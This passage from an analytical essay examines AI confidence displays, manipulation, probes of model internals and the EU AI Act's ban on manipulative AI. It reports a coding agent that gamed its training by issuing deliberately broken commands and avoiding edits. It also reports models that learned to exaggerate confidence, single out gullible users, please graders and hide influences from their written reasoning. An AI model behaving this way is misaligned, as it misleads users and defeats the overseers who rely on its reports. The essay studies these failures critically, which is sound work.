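0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to show those with more than a 25% chance. The designers don't build a separate human-response model. They presume that the system learns to predict acceptance internally. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The reward counts acceptance and not whether the code was right, although a programmer can often check.

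Frequent retraining also gives a system more chances to find loopholes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes Cursor's coding agent, which the company can retrain on users' responses and release again about every five hours. The agent learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because training discarded examples with broken commands. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. A confidence display trained this way might similarly learn to hedge if hedging carried no penalty.

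At five hours per version, such a system could produce more than 300 versions in the ten weeks between OpenAI's updates. Each version can adjust all of the model's parameters, so it can change how the model behaves for one kind of user or question without affecting the others. Cursor is also exploring versions for particular organisations. A designer who refits a display map by hand can adjust only two numbers, which apply to everyone.

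Speed and precision don't always go together. A company could refit α and β automatically every five hours, which would be fast but crude. It could also spend months reviewing a retrained language model, and that slower update could still contain very specific changes. Human review gives people time to object, but the company may overrule them, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

How often the display changes also affects whether users can learn it. Someone who checks 20 answers a day needs at least four days to collect the 80 outcomes needed to detect a ten-point exaggeration, and longer if the answers have different confidence figures. She could learn a display that changes every ten weeks, but if it changed substantially every five hours, she would see only about four outcomes from each version.

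## Intent, concealment and responsibility for the displayed number

Someone who cannot learn how a display works from experience has to rely on the designer to explain it. If the designer doesn't explain it, the display begins to look like manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed how philosophers and computer scientists use that word. They found no agreed definition, but sorted the common elements into four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

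### The four axes

Carroll and colleagues use "incentive" much as Krueger and colleagues do. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would raise its reward in training, whether or not the system ever adopts it. For example, an aid that earns a fee whenever someone follows its advice has an incentive to display high confidence.

A system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This excludes accidents, such as a misleading display that a system tries once while exploring at random. Carroll and colleagues review a test from Hal Ashton, under which a system intends a result if it had an alternative, can observe the result when it occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from the result. They stress that none of this implies that the system has a mind.

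Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. When she is aware of the attempt, Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion if she agrees to it and coercion if she doesn't.

By one definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. The drug manufacturer's perfectly calibrated display, which merged the 80% and 60% patients, left the doctor no worse off than she would have been with no aid, but worse off than with an honest one. Whether the display harmed her depends on which of these is the baseline.

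Carroll and colleagues were mainly interested in AI systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. Applying the axes to a hand-set map therefore means asking about the designer as well as the software:

| Arrangement | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set map | The designer may have one; the map has none | The designer's, perhaps recorded in writing | Low if the designer publishes the formula, high otherwise | Everyone with the same estimate sees the same distortion |
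| Fitted map | In the loss that the designer chose | The designer's, carried out by an optimizer | The formula is easy to publish, but the reasons for its values take longer to explain | As for a hand-set map, plus any errors in the human-response model |
| Display chosen for each case with a human-response model | In the target of the search | The search compares displays by their predicted effect on the person | Users can know the principle without being able to work out a particular display | Can fall on particular people |
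| Confidence-shaping policy | In the training reward | Hard to establish | The training method can be public while the strategy is unknown | Can fall on particular people, in ways nobody foresaw |

The search in the third row meets Ashton's test most clearly. It shows 88% to the woman who is certain the photograph is of Chicago, although it could have shown 70%. It has predicted that 88% will change her answer, and it scores better if she changes it. If the software also records her decision, the search meets all four conditions. A confidence-shaping policy might make a similar prediction internally, or it might only produce phrasing that training happened to reward, and its displays could be the same in both cases.

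### A secret map and a disclosed policy

Suppose a company sells a diagnostic aid and collects a fee for each answer a doctor accepts. An engineer knows doctors accept anything above 80%, writes a map that doubles the log-odds of the aid's confidence before it is displayed, and tells no one outside the company. A rival uses a proper scoring rule to train a language model to make its readers' forecasts accurate. The rival explains this to its users and publishes how often answers labelled "very likely" are right.

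The secret map is worse on incentives, intent and covertness, and probably on harm too. The engineer wants the doctors to believe something false, the company profits when they do, and the doctors have no way of knowing. The map's inability to learn doesn't make it better in any of these respects.

The engineer could describe the secret map in a sentence if a court demanded it. The rival can publish its objective, training data and error rates, but it can't disclose a strategy that nobody has noticed. LACIE's speaker learned to decline questions although its training examples contained no refusals, and the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to single out gullible users. Carroll and colleagues warn that even the designers of such models may not understand the manipulative strategies the models learn. In that case, the user doesn't know about the strategy even though nobody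 has hidden it from her.

Telling people about a system may also have unwanted effects. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, points to growing evidence that labeling a chatbot as AI can deepen people's trust in it. He is concerned with therapeutic chatbots, whose users may become attached even when they know they are talking to a machine. A published display map is more useful than such a label because readers can calculate with it. But a notice that only described the rival's model as "trained to inform you accurately" could reassure people without helping them interpret what it displays.

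### The case for well-meant distortion

One of the industrial designer Dieter Rams's principles is that good design is honest, so a product should not try to manipulate consumers with promises it can't keep (Pacific Standard, *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?*). In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) argue that deception is nevertheless common in interfaces, and that researchers had neglected its good uses because they were preoccupied with eliminating malicious deception. They define benevolent deception as "deception aimed at benefitting the user as well as the developer". To support it, they quote an earlier view that their field aims to deliver value, whereas traditional disciplines deliver truth.

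The argument for exaggerating the displayed confidence would be that a small exaggeration can get people to use good advice they would otherwise ignore. No display is neutral, because people misread honest figures too. A designer who knows how people misread these figures and leaves them unchanged has still chosen what people will believe.

Some of these distortions may not be deceptive. According to Carroll and colleagues, most definitions of deception require an intention to cause a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. When the estimate is 90% and a designer displays 97.5% so that a reader with compressed perception will believe 90%, the designer intends her to have a true belief, although the displayed number is wrong. A designer who displays 80% so that she will believe 80%, when the estimate is 70%, intends her to have a false belief, and only this case needs the defence that deception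 can be benevolent.

The obvious reply is that the user hasn't agreed to either distortion and can't correct for something she doesn't know about. Vodrahalli and colleagues, whose map made people more accurate on average, conceded that it could mislead them. A designer also can't anticipate everything people will do with a number. Suppose a doctor starts from even odds and consults two aids that use independent evidence and each estimate 70%. Combining the two figures correctly gives about 84%. If both aids secretly double their log-odds, each shows 84%, and the same calculation gives more than 96%. She may also repeat an inflated figure to a patient who then uses it to decide about surgery, although the designer modelled only the doctor's psychology.

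Designers can't assume that people would object if something were wrong, since Li and Yin's participants rated manipulated explanations about as highly as ordinary ones. Asking people whether a system influenced them can also give misleading answers, because, as Carroll and colleagues note, people may be mistaken about how the system works, and the question itself can prompt them to say yes.

People can, however, consent to being influenced. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a recommender system to influence her to learn more mathematics. A decision aid could similarly offer to adjust its figures for the way people read probabilities, and let users see the original estimate with one click.

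Such an offer would also help separate the two kinds of distortion. Someone who knows that she tends to read 90% as 79% may still do so, and a display that corrects for this could help her even after she has agreed to it. An exaggeration meant to make her believe 80% when the estimate is 70% stops working once she knows about it, so its designer is relying on her ignorance.

### Inspecting a display map

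An auditor can check a display map by logging each case's estimate and displayed confidence and comparing them. Suppose estimates of 60% are displayed as 69% and estimates of 80% as 94%. In log-odds, 0.41 becomes 0.80 and 1.39 becomes 2.75, so the map multiplies the log-odds by about 2 and adds almost nothing. Two pairs are enough to find the slope and intercept of a straight line, and further pairs test whether the map is linear in log-odds. If the same estimate appears with two different displayed confidences, the software isn't using a fixed display map.

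An auditor can't tell from the log alone whether a company inflated the estimate itself and then displayed it unchanged, so they also have to compare the estimates with outcomes. They can't infer the designer's purpose from the gap between estimate and display either, because a wish to help people and a wish to sell more can lead to the same parameters.

This method also works for many rules that treat each case differently. If the software used a search like Li and Yin's to choose a confidence figure, it would still start from an estimate that an auditor could log. The auditor would then have to sort the gaps between the estimates and the displayed figures by patient, user or insurer to find out whom they affect.

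### Recovering an estimate that nobody wrote down

A language model that writes "probably New York" may never have computed a separate estimate of its confidence. The auditor then has to reconstruct one, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) compares how much computation the main methods need. Asking the model for its confidence adds little computation, but the model's stated confidence is what the auditor is investigating. Sampling the model's answer k times and measuring how often the answers agree takes k times as much computation as a single run. Reading the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, takes about as much computation as one run but requires access to the model's internals.

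Anyone who can query the model can use repeated sampling, but it is imprecise unless the auditor takes many samples. If the model would give the same answer 70% of the time, the measured agreement has a standard error of about 14 percentage points with 10 samples and about 6 with 50. A more serious problem is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and taking more samples doesn't fix this.

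To read activations, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and leaves the model itself unchanged. In the simplest case, if h is the list of activations at some point in the text, the probe's estimate that the answer is right is

1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where w assigns a weight to each activation and b is a constant. Researchers run the model on questions whose answers they know, choose the w and b that best predict which of its answers are right, and then test the probe on new questions.

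Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used a probe of this general kind on three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times to measure how often it was right, then trained the probe to predict that rate from the activations. In one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with measured accuracy when they grouped questions of similar accuracy. On new questions, it explained 55% of the variation in accuracy. The activations contained this useful information even when nobody had asked the model about confidence, though it is far from a log of the model's estimates.

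A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state, explaining 85% of the variation. The two probes relied on almost entirely different patterns of activation. The cosine similarity between their weights, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, stayed below 0.04. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but fails to use it when stating its confidence.

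Miao and Ungar also changed the stated confidence directly, by adding a multiple of a fixed pattern to the model's activations. This moved Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on mathematics questions from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%. An operator could use the same technique to secretly raise or lower the stated confidence of an otherwise entirely learned model by setting a single number by hand. Miao and Ungar used it to bring stated confidence closer to the probe's estimate, which cut the calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

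### How well probes work

Other studies from 2026 also find that probes are better calibrated than models' stated confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with 8 billion parameters that its developers had trained to forecast world events. The probe's ECE was much lower than that of the model's stated confidence. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes did better than stated confidence in all three domains it tested, although the gains in mathematics were modest. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), stated confidence was initially nearly useless because models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The spread of the probabilities they gave to possible next words was a much better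 guide.

A probe's better calibration is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it may seem. Researchers train the probe on right and wrong answers without giving the model's stated confidence the same correction. Rescaling confidence figures changes their calibration but not their order, so a display map fitted to past outcomes might achieve some of the same improvement. Sarfati and colleagues point out that a probe can be well calibrated and still be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

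*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) studied models that reason in writing before they answer, and placed a probe at the point where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. The probe was far better calibrated than the stated confidence, including on sets of questions it had not been trained on. It also separated right answers from wrong ones well overall, but mainly by distinguishing questions the model knew about from those it did not. An auditor could use such a probe to find topics on which the model overstates its confidence, but should be more cautious about using it to judge a single answer.

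An auditor who reads a model's written reasoning instead of its activations can miss what influenced the forecast. Sarfati and colleagues tested this by removing news articles from the forecasting model's input. When a removal strongly affected the forecast, the reasoning failed to reflect the change 23% of the time. The size of a forecast's change had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the change in the probe's activations, but only 0.22 with the change in the reasoning. The reasoning was more reliable when the researchers planted false articles, since the model concealed their influence only 2.9% of the time.

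A probe can also read a model's state correctly but fail to predict what the model will do. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) makes this point about probes that detect whether a model is working from corrupted input. In that study, the models' stated confidence behaved like a yes-or-no check on whether the output looked plausible, and did not reflect earlier errors in the calculation.

The difference between a logged estimate and a probe's estimate matters for any accusation of exaggeration. With a display map, the software computes the displayed number from the logged estimate. A probe's estimate is the best one that an auditor could extract, and the model may not have used it. If the probe gives 60% and the model writes "90%", the model may have overstated what it had worked out, or it may have failed to use the information. Miao and Ungar's results favour the second explanation for the models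 they tested. Arghal and colleagues could rule it out in the Confidence Game only because they told the language model its true odds.

These comparisons mostly use small models whose activations are available to anyone. Companies rarely give outsiders that access to commercial systems, so an independent auditor would usually be limited to sampling and records of outcomes. The models were also trained to answer questions or make forecasts, not to influence a reader, so it is unclear whether probes would work as well on a confidence-shaping policy.

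### What the EU AI Act prohibits

The European Union's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, bans certain manipulative uses of AI. Its Article 5(1)(a) applies when four conditions hold together:

1. A company or other organisation places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
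4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that violates it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An amending law that took effect in July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, but left Article 5(1)(a) unchanged.

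How the ban applies to a displayed confidence is a matter of interpretation. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, are not binding, and their discussion of manipulation does not mention confidence displays. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, adds that each case needs its own assessment. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reports no known enforcement action under any of the Act's bans as of April 2026.

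Because the third condition uses the word "or", a bad purpose is enough to satisfy it but is not necessary. The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that its provider designed to promote a healthy lifestyle. If the chatbot encourages some users to exercise dangerously, and the provider has not taken suitable precautions, the ban can apply even though the provider never wanted this. Likewise, a company could not avoid the ban on the grounds that its engineer meant well, in the case of the secret map, or that no engineer had chosen the model's wording, in the case of the rival.

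The requirement of significant harm would keep many displays outside the ban. An aid that exaggerates its confidence about city photographs is very unlikely to meet it, while one that persuades doctors to perform needless operations might. The Commission also regards a chatbot that subliminally steers people to give up smoking as outside the ban, because the long-term benefit outweighs their temporary discomfort. Similar reasoning could probably exempt a well-meant display map if it improved people's decisions. It applies less easily to a map that helps most patients but seriously harms a few, a case the guidelines don't discuss. EU consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, so it might cover milder distortions in products sold to the public. The Commission notes that even accurate information can be misleading under this law if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision.

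Disclosure helps a company's case. The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion partly by whether people know about the influence and can freely choose it. For example, it does not consider it manipulative for a language-learning system to use subliminal techniques with its users' informed consent. A decision aid that asked users before adjusting its confidence figures would be in a similar position.

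### Whose intent it is

The second condition is harder to apply to a trained system, because "purposefully" suggests that somebody has a purpose. While the law was still a draft, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* to identify purposefully manipulative techniques by three of Carroll and colleagues' axes: incentives, intent and covertness. They proposed to judge a system's intent from its behaviour, so systematically exaggerating to users who are easily persuaded could count as purposeful even if nobody had planned it.

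The European Commission's guidelines reach a similar result by extending the ban to systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", and cite Carroll and colleagues' paper in support. A system might learn manipulative techniques from examples in its training data, or because they raise the approval it receives in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The guidelines also allow that the objective of distorting behaviour may belong to the provider, the organisation using the system, or the system itself. Merely incidental behaviour falls outside the ban, as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm that is reasonably likely.

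Whether a confidence-shaping policy's exaggeration counts as incidental would therefore depend largely on its source. If a model trained on approval states 95% when it is right 70% of the time, and approval rises with stated confidence, then training rewarded the exaggeration, so it is hard to call incidental. If a model trained for accurate beliefs is overconfident about one rare disease because its training data included few examples, the overconfidence is more naturally described as incidental.

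A designer's good intentions don't transfer to the system either. Højmark and colleagues' experiments suggest that someone may reward a policy for informing readers and get one that has learned to please the grader. Conversely, a system can pass Ashton's test even when a person gave it its purpose. The language model in the Confidence Game could have reported honestly, it predicted how the user would respond, and it stood to gain a fee, but the researchers had told it to maximize its payoff. Attributing intent to the model describes how it produced the exaggeration but doesn't move the blame from the people who set the goal.

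Carroll and colleagues take the same view. They use "intent" to identify systems that reliably act on a bad incentive, and insist that designers remain responsible for safety even when a system behaves unpredictably. Laws differ on how much intent matters. According to their survey, manipulating financial markets must be intentional to be illegal in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Most American laws against deceptive trading don't require proof of intent, but courts still treat it as important evidence.

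Where the law doesn't require intent, responsibility depends largely on foreseeability. Under the Commission's guidelines, it matters whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the significant harm and whether it took appropriate steps to prevent it. A system's opacity may also affect whether its techniques count as a cause of the harm, but the guidelines don't specify whether this would help or hurt the company. Unlike the designer of a hand-set map, a company that trains a confidence display can't work out every display in advance. But by now it could hardly claim to be surprised if a reward for approval or sales taught the system to exaggerate, because researchers have published several experiments in which such rewards led to deception.
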